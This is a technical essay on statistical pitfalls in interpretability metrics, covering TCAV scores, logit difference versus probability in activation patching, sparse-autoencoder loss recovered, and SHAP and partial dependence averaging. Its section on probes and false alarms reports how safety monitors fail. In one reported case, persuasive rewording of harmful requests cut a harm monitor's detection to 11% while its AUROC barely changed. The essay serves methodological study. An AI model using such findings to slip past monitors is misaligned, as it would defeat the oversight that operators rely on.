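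Many researchers compare the scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5. If 30 random CAVs had a mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation of 0.05, $t$ in the worked example would drop to 2.3, which is significant at the 5% level but not at 1%. This comparison can also lead to odd interpretations. *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI* (2021) reports only scores that differed significantly from those of random CAVs, and calls one of 0.49 very high, though 0.49 is usually considered neutral. It could be high if random CAVs scored far lower, but a reader would need to see the random CAVs' scores to judge.

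The t-test may also give significant results for noise. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tested concepts and classes that ought to be unrelated, such as textures and "great white shark". TCAV with a t-test found a significant effect in every case. They proposed a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept pictures, trains CAVs on the shuffled sets, and counts how often their scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real CAV's score. For the shark, this reduced the rate of significant results from 100% to 60%. Combined with their own sensitivity measure, which takes a real step along the CAV instead of using the gradient, it reduced the rate to 13%, and to zero after a correction for multiple tests.

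Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't know whether the network really ignored texture when identifying sharks. Some of the "false positives" may have been real effects too small to matter, which a significance test isn't designed to distinguish from large ones. The permutation test also doesn't help when the last step is linear. Every CAV then scores 0 or 1, including the shuffled ones, so all are equally far from 0.5 and no concept can pass. The test would reject both stripes and grassland at that layer, although the t-test would accept them.

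A significant result applies only to the layer and trained model tested. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested whether a ruler in the picture affected the answers of a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The score was higher than for random CAVs at one layer and lower at another, although the CAVs for the two layers were almost equally accurate. They also tested 16 concepts and six classes in an ImageNet classifier. For 14% of the concept-class pairs, the effect had a different direction in at least a quarter of the layers than in the majority. Nicolson and colleagues explain that CAVs from different layers can represent different aspects of a concept, so each layer is a separate test.

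Retraining can reverse the direction too. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* tested a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Of nine combinations of concept and layer depth, three gave consistent results across five models trained from different random starting points, two were inconclusive and four showed signs of an unstable direction. This may not matter to someone auditing a single deployed model, but a claim about how such models detect the condition would need to hold across retrained copies. *ICON decomposition* (2026) still lists instability as one of two main problems with CAV-based scores, and notes that the scores can shift substantially with small changes to the concept examples.

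### A smooth vote

Schnoor and colleagues trace the instability to the jump from 0 to 1 at zero sensitivity. Their method, α-TCAV, replaces the jump with a smooth curve, so that each photograph contributes

$$\Phi(\alpha S).$$

A sensitivity of zero contributes 0.5, large negative sensitivities contribute almost 0, and large positive ones contribute almost 1. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the method becomes ordinary TCAV, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, every photograph contributes 0.5.

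They propose two values for $\alpha$:

$$\alpha^\dagger = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}, \qquad \alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}}.$$

With $\alpha^\dagger$, the result is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the observed sensitivity and no prior opinion about the true value. With $\alpha^*$, the result has the same expected value as the average of $s$ ordinary runs on equal shares of the data. Under the model, its variance is never larger than the variance of that average, and for a neutral concept it is about a third lower.

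The noise differs between photographs, so when scoring a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues divide each photograph's sensitivity $S$ by its standard deviation $\tau$ across possible CAVs. If the CAV is a difference of means, $\tau$ is easy to compute. The dot product of the photograph's gradient with the activations of each concept example and each random example gives one number per example, and $\tau$ is the ordinary standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages. With $\alpha^\dagger$, each photograph contributes $\Phi(S/\tau)$, which is one minus the p-value of a one-sided test of whether the sensitivity is positive. The table compares the methods for several values of $S/\tau$, with $\alpha^*$ set to match five runs.

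| $S/\tau$ | Ordinary TCAV | With $\alpha^\dagger$ | With $\alpha^*$, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.93 |

Smoothing reduces the instability but doesn't always remove it. If a photograph's true sensitivity is exactly zero, $S/\tau$ has the same distribution however much data the researcher collects. The standard deviation of the photograph's contribution is 0.5 with ordinary TCAV, 0.29 with $\alpha^\dagger$ and 0.18 with $\alpha^*$ for five runs. More data doesn't reduce any of these standard deviations. The smoothed versions stay as variable as before because both choices of $\alpha$ grow as the noise shrinks. With a fixed $\alpha$, the contribution itself would settle at a value of 0.5.

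Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on bird photographs labelled with visible attributes. They used ten attributes, ten species and three trained networks, and drew 250 CAVs for each setting from 40, 160 or 400 examples. Ordinary TCAV had the most variable class scores and the $\alpha^*$ version the least. The variance fell with more data for every method, including ordinary TCAV, so it doesn't always plateau. Smoothing hardly changed how the methods ranked the concepts.

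To check the probabilities, Schnoor and colleagues needed a "true" sign for each photograph, which they took from a CAV trained on a large separate set of examples. When that CAV was trained on all the examples pooled, the $\alpha^\dagger$ version predicted the signs best. But some attributes are more common in certain species, so a pooled CAV may partly represent species. When they built the reference CAV by comparing birds only within each species, $\alpha^*$ was generally more reliable. So a probability can be well calibrated for the sign of the sensitivity to a CAV even if that CAV doesn't quite represent the intended concept. The experiments didn't test whether the scores reflect the size of an effect.

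### One large run or several small ones

A researcher with 2,000 random examples can train one CAV on all of them or, for example, five CAVs on 400 each. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend training several CAVs on modest samples to get a stable TCAV score, while Schnoor and colleagues recommend training a single CAV on all the data and combining it with the smooth vote. Both would train one CAV on all the data if the goal were a precise CAV, such as for steering a model.

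Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the data makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Under their model, the comparison depends on how large a photograph's true sensitivity is relative to the noise in a CAV trained on all the data.

| True sensitivity divided by noise | Expected score, one run | Variance, one run | Expected score, mean of five runs | Variance, mean of five runs |
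|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Splitting makes the score much steadier for neutral and weak concepts, but slightly less steady for the strongest concept in the table. It also moves that concept's score further from 1, the correct answer to whether the sensitivity is positive. Low variance isn't enough to recommend a method, because a method that always returned 0.5 would have no variance.

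The smooth vote removes most of the reason to split the data. Schnoor and colleagues prove that if CAVs are normally distributed with a known covariance, the $\alpha^*$ score equals the average score the separate runs would give, once the CAV from all the data is known. The researcher therefore gets the benefit of averaging without training the extra CAVs. The result may not be exact when the covariance is estimated, but their score still seems the better default for anyone who can estimate the noise. Someone whose software returns only the ordinary sign count has a good reason to follow Wenkmann and Garreau when concepts are weak.

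### Certain but tiny effects

The $\alpha^\dagger$ score measures how likely it is that the effect is positive. With enough data, it approaches 1 for any real positive effect, as Schnoor and colleagues' simulations show. In the earlier example, stripes had a sensitivity of 1.6 and grassland 0.002. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.1 for both and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the observed sensitivities equal the true ones.

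| Examples | Noise $\tau$ | Score for grassland | Score for stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 40,000 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 100 examples, the scores are far apart because nobody can be sure of the sign for grassland. At 40,000, they are the same to two decimal places, although the sensitivity to stripes is still 800 times as large. The network hasn't changed. The method is working correctly, since the effect of grassland is positive, but anyone who reads the score as importance will be misled more badly as the number of examples grows.

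Schnoor and colleagues say that α-TCAV takes the magnitude of a sensitivity into account as well as its sign. This is true when $\alpha$ is fixed. If $\alpha = 1$, stripes score 0.95 and grassland 0.50, however many examples there are. But with a fixed $\alpha$, the score again depends on the units of the activations. Making the layer's activations ten times larger, as in the earlier example, would lower the score for stripes to 0.56. Dividing by the noise solves this, but the score then measures size only relative to the noise.

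As with ordinary TCAV, a class average of 0.5 can also still hide strong effects in opposite directions.

For each photograph, the calculation already produces the two numbers a reader needs, an estimate of the sensitivity ($S$) and its uncertainty ($\tau$). The information about size is lost only when the method divides one by the other. With 10,000 examples, a researcher could instead report 1.6 ± 0.001 for stripes and 0.002 ± 0.001 for grassland. Reporting these numbers also avoids the instability of the sign count. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that the variance of a sensitivity falls as $1/N$ even when its true value is zero, so a borderline photograph makes the result unstable only if its sensitivity is reduced to a plus or a minus.

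## Ceiling effects in bounded and normalised scores

A TCAV score of 1 stays the same however strong the concept becomes. Scores that account for size can have a similar problem near their upper limit. Some, such as probabilities, are bounded by definition. Others divide a result by a baseline, and if the baseline is bad enough, almost any result looks close to perfect. Either way, the result is what statisticians call a ceiling effect, in which large differences are squeezed into the last percent or two of the scale.

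### Probabilities near 1

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the logit of the right answer is higher than that of the wrong one by $d$. The probability of the right answer is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

If ablating an attention head lowers $d$ from 10 to 6, the odds in favour of the right answer fall by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. But the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9975, which is hard to see on a chart, so the head looks harmless to remove. If $d$ had started at 2, the same loss of 4 logits would have lowered the probability from 0.88 to 0.12.

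The ceiling also prevents effects from adding up in probability. Suppose two heads each contribute 4 logits to a logit difference of 10. Ablating either one lowers the probability by 0.24 percentage points, but ablating both reduces the difference to 2 and lowers the probability by 12 points. In logits, the effects do add up, with 4 for each head and 8 for both.

How much this matters depends on the model's confidence. In a much-studied task, GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 between the two names, or odds of 33 to 1. Reducing that difference by one logit lowers the two-way probability of "Mary" by about 5 percentage points, which is easy to see, but the same reduction from a difference of 10 lowers it by less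 than 0.01 percentage points.

In 2023, researchers were using both probability and logit difference to measure the effects of activation patching. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether the choice mattered. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", swapped the landmark for another, then restored the original activations of five neighbouring layers at a time. An influential earlier hypothesis was that the model retrieves such facts at the last word fragment of the subject. Measured in probability, the effects there added up to 4.33 times those at the middle fragments of the subject. In logit difference, the ratio was only 1.22, which is much weaker evidence that the last fragment plays a special role.

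Saturation near 1 probably wasn't the main cause, because the model got only 49% of these facts right. Probability also distorts effects in the steep middle part of its curve.

Zhang and Nanda's other main example was a floor effect, the same problem at the bottom of the scale. GPT-2 small has two heads that work against the right name in the "John and Mary" task. To find such heads, Zhang and Nanda changed the sentence so that the other name became correct, restored one head at a time, and looked for effects at least two standard deviations from the mean. In the changed sentence, the original name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which missed the detection threshold of 0.027, although they did detect that head using logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability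 started at 0.0005, and they could not detect either head from the change in probability.

They recommended logit difference, and this has become the usual choice. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most when measures disagree, and warn that the logarithm of the probability isn't a way out. In the example above, it moves only from −0.00005 to −0.0025. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a normalised version of the logit difference is now standard:

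$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

The normalised patching score is 0 if patching changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the model's original preference. It has no strict ceiling, and some circuits score above 1. But the score is divided by the gap in logits between the clean and corrupted runs, which removes the unit. Readers therefore need the gap to interpret the score, since 0.4 means 4 logits if the gap is 10 logits and 0.4 logits if the gap is 1.

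### A very low bar for sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

$x$ stands for the activations, $d_j$ is the direction that represents feature $j$, and $z_j$ is how active that feature is. Nearly all the $z_j$ are zero for any one word; an autoencoder might use 64 of several thousand features. Researchers hope each feature has a meaning people can recognise, such as legal terminology.

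The reconstruction is never exact. To find out whether the errors matter, researchers replace the original activations with the reconstruction and check how well the model still predicts text. They use the average cross-entropy loss, where the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better.

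A popular summary is "loss recovered", which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines as

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when all the activations at that layer are set to zero. Suppose the losses are 12 with zeros, 3.0 for the intact model and 3.2 with the reconstruction. The score is then $1 - 0.2/9$, or 97.8%.

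A loss of 12 is terrible, since GPT-2 would have a loss of only 10.8 if it gave all 50,257 word fragments in its vocabulary the same probability. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that even a loss of almost 10 is worse than that of a unigram model, which ignores the context and predicts each fragment by how common it is. The table shows how the score depends on the baseline. Its third column is the typical (geometric mean) fall in the probability of the correct next fragment.

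| Loss with reconstruction | Rise in loss | Fall in probability of the next fragment | Loss recovered, baseline 12 | Loss recovered, baseline 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.05 | 0.05 | 5% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 18% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| 3.9 | 0.9 | 59% | 90.0% | 77.5% |

In the last row, the model typically gives the right fragment less than half the probability it used to, but the autoencoder still scores 90%.

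Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, objected to the zero baseline for this reason. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But a language model trained from scratch would need 10% of GPT-4's training compute to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted, so by this measure the missing 1.8% was equivalent to a 90% reduction in training compute.

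The two numbers are so far apart partly because loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. Suppose that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.2 nats. A reconstruction that raises the loss by 0.2 nats is then equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute, regardless of how much zeroing the activations raises the loss. The conversion could make a small increase in loss look dramatic to readers who don't know this. It also requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which OpenAI had for GPT-4 and most outside researchers don't have. But it compares the damaged model with real, weaker models rather than with a model that has a whole layer set to zero, which nobody would use.

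### What newer evaluations report

The simplest alternative is the rise in loss itself, which is 0.2 nats in the worked example. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of two main accuracy measures for a large set of autoencoders released by Google. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) calls it a key metric and describes a short extra round of training that cuts it by 20–50%. In the worked example, halving the rise would move loss recovered only from 97.8% to 98.9%, so a real improvement would look negligible.

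Other researchers keep loss recovered and add to it. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports it next to the raw rise in loss. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the zeros with the average activation, so that a score of 0 means the reconstruction does no better than the average. It also reports the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) still uses the old reading. It reports 98.3% of loss recovered for autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, almost the same score as Gao and colleagues', and concludes that the reconstructions preserve the model's predictive behaviour. In the same table, the reconstructions explain only 77.6% of the variance in the activations. The conclusion may still be right, since the missing variance may have little effect on the model's predictions, but the 98.3% isn't enough to support it.

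A good score may also not carry over to other tasks. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about pictures. Loss recovered on captioned images was fairly competitive with work on text-only models. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell only slightly when they inserted the reconstructions for the image parts of the input, but when they inserted them everywhere, it dropped to near chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. They suspect that the questions were too different from the captions used to train the autoencoders. If so, the score was accurate for captions but did not measure how well the reconstructions would work on the questions.

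*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) still includes loss recovered, but as one of eight measures. The researchers consider a good trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features necessary but not sufficient. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, did slightly worse than its main rivals on that trade-off but best on five of the eight measures. They do not combine the eight into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

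Variance explained, the other common measure, can have a generous baseline of its own. It divides the squared error of the reconstruction by the squared distance of the activations from their average. In many language models, a few activations are enormous, and nearly all of that distance lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show what follows. Let $w$ be the share of the variance along the dominant direction. If the autoencoder reproduces that direction almost perfectly, then

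$$\text{unexplained overall} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{unexplained elsewhere}.$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, about 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction. An autoencoder failed to explain 33% of the remaining variance, but that remainder was only about 0.11% of the total. This left about 0.04% of the total unexplained, so the variance explained could be reported as 99.96%.

The 99.96% is hard to defend, even though the model uses the dominant direction to control where its attention heads look. That direction takes only a single number to record, and people train autoencoders to find out about everything else. To fix this, Delisle and Tan leave the direction out of the autoencoder's training, add it back afterwards, and report the error on the remainder separately.

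The problem is also far from universal. Among autoencoders released by other groups, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the overall unexplained share in Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times in three other collections. In Qwen Scope it was about 99 times the overall share, but this fell to about 1.03 times after Delisle and Tan removed the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme values.

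### Probes and false alarms

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. Researchers often report its accuracy or its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a probe monitors a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. It catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy is 99.0%, but it raises 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. A probe that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

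AUROC is better than accuracy here because it doesn't depend on how rare harmful requests are. Its weakness is that it combines results from all thresholds instead of measuring performance at a chosen one. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful inputs caught against the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged. The region under the curve where fewer than 1% of harmless inputs are flagged is 0.01 wide, so it can add at most 0.01 to the area. For a monitor that handles a million requests, that region may be the only part that matters.

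Suppose two monitors each have an AUROC of 0.99. The first scores 98% of harmful inputs above every harmless input, and scores the other 2% no differently from harmless inputs. The second scores 1% of harmless inputs above every harmful input, and the rest below every harmful input. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on at most 0.5% of harmless inputs, the first monitor catches 98% of harmful inputs and the second catches none.

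Real monitors also show a large gap between AUROC and useful detection, though a less extreme one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for language model agents. One had an AUROC of 0.957. With a threshold chosen to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught 64% of the cases it was supposed to catch, and with a limit of 10%, 74%. Both results were below the 80% minimum the researchers had set in advance.

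*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tests probes that detect when a model uses a software tool incorrectly. When set to catch 90% of these errors, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct uses in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50–60% in models with about 8 billion.

When failures are rarer, a smaller share of a detector's alarms is correct. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculates that if a detector of failed agent runs has a false-alarm rate of 10%, a quarter of its alarms are correct when 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are correct when 1% of runs fail.

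AUROC can also stay high while a monitor stops working. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a detector whose AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when requests were reworded. But of the harmful requests it flagged in plain wording, it flagged only 11% after they were rephrased persuasively. This can happen if rewording lowers every request's score by a similar amount. The order stays the same, so AUROC hardly changes, but most of the harmful requests fall below the fixed threshold for flagging.

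### Controls that also score high

Even a probe with few errors may reveal little about the model, because it might score as well without using anything the model has learned. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations can almost always fit 2,000 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on new examples exposes this memorising, since the score drops to chance. A stricter control gives each word a random label and keeps it the same in every sentence. A probe can then do well on new sentences by memorising each word's label, so only the margin by which the real task's score exceeds the control's is evidence that the model represents the property of interest. Running the same probe on an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the input alone.

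Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to autoencoders. They trained some normally and others with parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. Among other things, they tested how well individual features worked as probes for known concepts. The normal autoencoders scored 0.72 and the restricted ones 0.69. The normal autoencoders scored 0.90 for how interpretable their features were, and the restricted ones scored 0.87.

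Some of the restricted autoencoders were less random than this suggests. In one version, each feature's direction could move as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. This allows a component of up to 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, so the autoencoder could still learn a good deal. The comparison makes a score of 0.72 or 0.90 much less impressive, but it doesn't prove that normal training finds nothing meaningful.

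A test in which the true features were known supports the same doubt. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations out of 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

The natural control for a monitor is a signal that takes less compute and doesn't use activations, such as transcript length, since a failing agent may produce a longer transcript. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, activations were the only signal that did detectably better than transcript length. The harm monitors in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* did no better than the model's own behaviour when both had the same false alarm rate.

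The ceiling can also hide a real advantage over a control. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* compares two monitors on 762 new requests. The monitor without access to activations had an AUROC of 0.907, and the one that used activations had 0.942. The AUROCs differ by only 0.035, but with false alarms limited to 5%, the monitor that used activations caught 71% of the cases, compared with 62% for the control, and its actual false-alarm rate was 1.8%, compared with 3.3%.

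### When a bounded score is the right choice

Some questions are about the bounded quantity itself. If a hospital wants to know whether removing a component would change a model's answers, a fall from 0.99995 to 0.9975 is the correct result, and it is reassuring. The logit difference instead measures how much the component contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using accuracy to search for components, but they accept it as a good test of a circuit someone has already proposed, because people ultimately care about getting the answer right.

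Logit difference is more prone than probability to make a patch that merely breaks the model look as if it restored the right answer. In a corrupted run, the wrong answer's logit is usually higher than the right answer's, say by 4. If a patch pushes all the model's predictions towards a uniform distribution, the logit difference rises from −4 towards 0, but the probability of the right answer among 50,000 possible tokens stays tiny. Probabilities also make it easier to compare models whose logits have different scales, which is one reason *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports both.

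Loss recovered is harmless when comparing autoencoders on the same layer of the same model with the same text. The two reference losses are then constant, so the score ranks the autoencoders in the same order as the raw rise in loss. If a paper reports both losses alongside the percentage, readers can also calculate the rise itself. Across layers or models, the reference losses change, and a higher percentage may only mean that zeroing the activations raises the loss more.

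AUROC is useful for choosing between probes before anyone knows how many false alarms users can tolerate. Once users have set a limit, the share of harmful cases caught within that limit is a better measure, but estimating it requires enough harmless examples to measure the false-alarm rate. With 1,000 harmless examples, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single false alarm, so the test can't reliably distinguish a monitor that would raise 1,000 false alarms per million requests from one that would raise 3,000.

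## Averaging feature effects over inputs

An average over inputs has no upper limit, but opposite effects can cancel out in it, and a few large effects can look the same as many small ones. Both problems are easy to see in models that use tables of data, where each row is a person, a house or a day and each column is a named feature. Researchers usually summarise such a model with a curve or a bar that shows an average for each feature.

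### One curve per input

Suppose a model predicts house prices, and a researcher wants to know how it uses a house's age. The researcher takes one house, changes its age to 0, 10, 20 years and so on while keeping everything else fixed, and records each prediction. The line through these predictions is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*.

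The average of these curves over all houses is the older and more common partial dependence plot:

$$\text{PD}_j(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(t, x^{(i)}_{-j}\right).$$

Here $t$ is the value given to feature $j$, and $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ is the other features of input $i$, which keep their real values. The method also works for categorical features. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* gives the example of a model that predicts daily bike rentals. To get the value for summer, the researcher sets the season to summer for every day in the data and averages the predictions.

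If the effect of age doesn't depend on anything else about the house, all the ICE curves have the same shape and differ only in height, so their average describes every house well. But features often interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another. The curves can then have different shapes, and the average may not resemble any of them. Goldstein and colleagues point out that the original work on partial dependence recommended the method only where interactions are fairly weak.

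### An effect that reverses

Molnar and colleagues show how badly the average can mislead with simulated data from the formula

$$Y = 3X_1 - 6X_2 + 12X_2\,\mathbb{1}(X_3 \geq 0) + \epsilon.$$

The three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a little random noise. The symbol $\mathbb{1}(X_3 \geq 0)$ equals 1 if $X_3$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. So the slope of $X_2$ is −6 when $X_3$ is negative, and −6 + 12 = +6 when it isn't. If $s$ is +1 or −1 to match, the formula without noise is simply

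$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 6sx_2.$$

Every ICE curve for $X_2$ is a straight line. As $X_2$ goes from −1 to 1, half the lines rise by 12 and half fall by 12. Their average at $X_2 = t$ is $3 \times 0 + 6t \times 0 = 0$ for every $t$, so the partial dependence plot is flat. The plot for $X_1$ rises by 6. A reader who sees only the two average curves would conclude that the model uses $X_1$ and ignores $X_2$, although $X_2$ can move every prediction twice as far as $X_1$ can.

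The average curve for $X_3$ is flat too. Moving $X_3$ from just below zero to zero changes the prediction by $12x_2$, which is positive for half the inputs and negative for the rest.

A trained model shows the same pattern. Molnar and colleagues fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to 1,000 simulated rows. The average curve for $X_2$ showed almost no influence, but the individual curves spread out in both directions. Goldstein and colleagues had already found this pattern with a nearly identical formula and another type of model, and they called the conclusion that $X_2$ doesn't matter "plainly wrong".

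The flat line is correct for someone who raises $X_2$ for a random row without knowing $X_3$, because the expected change in the prediction is zero.

### Three equal bars

A popular alternative, SHAP, splits each prediction into contributions from the features, measured from the model's average output. Imagine revealing the features of one input to the model in a random order. Each time, the expected output changes, and the feature just revealed gets the credit. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

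$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right].$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ of the other $d - 1$ features. The term $v(S)$ is the expected output when the features in $S$ have their real values and the remaining features vary as they do in the data.

In the simulation, $X_1$ contributes $3x_1$ in every order. Revealing $X_2$ before $X_3$ changes nothing, because the effect could equally well be positive or negative. Revealing it after $X_3$ adds $6sx_2$. Both orders are equally common, so $X_2$ gets half of $6sx_2$, and by the same argument $X_3$ gets the other half:

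$$\phi_1 = 3x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = \phi_3 = 3sx_2.$$

The table gives the values for two inputs that differ only in $X_3$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Prediction | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $\phi_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −4.2 | 0.6 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

Most people summarise a whole model by averaging the absolute values, as the bar chart in the SHAP software library does by default. The averages of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ are both 0.5, so the mean absolute Shapley value is $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ for all three features. The chart therefore has three equal bars, although $X_1$ has the same effect on everyone, the effect of $X_2$ reverses, and $X_3$ acts only as a switch.

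All three sets of Shapley values are uniform between −3 and 3, so every summary of one feature's Shapley values is the same for all three features. This includes the spread, the fraction positive and even a full histogram, so adding any of them to the chart wouldn't help. The features differ only in how their Shapley values relate to the feature's own values. A plot of each feature's Shapley values against the feature's own values would show a rising line for $X_1$, a cross for $X_2$ and a shapeless cloud for $X_3$.

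Lundberg and colleagues used this kind of plot on their model of mortality risk. Many people in the data had a systolic blood pressure of 180, but its contribution to the predicted risk varied with age, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more when it started early.

### Common and rare effects

The mean absolute value can also be the same for a common, small effect and a rare, large one, as models B and E in the loan example showed. A version of the SHAP documentation says that the default order of features favours broad average effects over rare, large ones, and suggests sorting by the largest absolute value for finding large effects on individuals. The postcode would then score 1 in model B and 10 in model E. But a maximum depends on a single row, which may be a data error, and adding rows can raise the maximum but never lower it.

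### Importance for accuracy

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, propose a summary called SAGE that answers a different question. SAGE measures how much each feature improves the model's accuracy, so it needs the correct answers as well as the predictions. The starting point is

$$v(S) = \text{loss of the average prediction} - \text{loss using only the features in } S,$$

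where the loss is a measure of error, such as the squared error. The Shapley formula then divides the total improvement among the features.

In the simulation, knowing $X_1$ lowers the mean squared error by 3. Knowing only $X_2$ or only $X_3$ doesn't lower it, but knowing both lowers it by 12. The SAGE values are therefore 3, 6 and 6. The mean absolute Shapley values were equal because SHAP halves the joint contribution of $X_2$ and $X_3$ on each input before averaging. SAGE instead halves the reduction in squared error, which is four times as large for the pair as for $X_1$.

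SAGE assigns importance to $X_2$, whose curve is flat, but it can't show that the effect reverses. Data from the formula $3X_1 + 4.24X_2 + 4.24X_3$, in which no effect reverses, would produce almost the same three values.

A feature can also influence predictions without improving them. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 features of pure noise to predict a target that was also noise. The mean absolute Shapley values showed that the model relied on many of the features, but all of them were irrelevant by an accuracy-based measure, the loss of accuracy on new data after shuffling a feature. Both results are correct. But an accuracy-based measure is a poor way to check whether a model uses ethnicity, because a harmful reliance on ethnicity that doesn't improve predictions could score close to zero.

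Covert and colleagues note that a SAGE value is the average of Shapley values computed for the loss on each input, so positive and negative contributions can also cancel here. Lundberg and colleagues showed that the separate values can be useful, using a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They trained it on the first year of data and simulated its use over the next three. Two thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but plotting the room 6 feature's contribution to the error over time clearly showed when it began.

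### Measuring how much the curves differ

The simplest fix is to show the ICE curves as well as their average. But when the curves start at very different heights, a reader may not notice that their shapes differ. Goldstein and colleagues therefore centre the curves, subtracting from each its value at a chosen point so that they all start at zero.

They tried this on a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The average curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight decline. The centred curves fanned out, differing by up to about 14% of the full range of prices. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggested why. Where homes had more rooms than the median, the predicted price tended to rise with age, and elsewhere it tended to fall.

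Plotting the slopes of the curves can show where the curves diverge. In the random forest that Molnar and colleagues trained, the slopes for $X_2$ differed most near zero. The true slopes differ by 12 everywhere, so the larger difference near zero probably comes from the forest approximating a straight line with steps.

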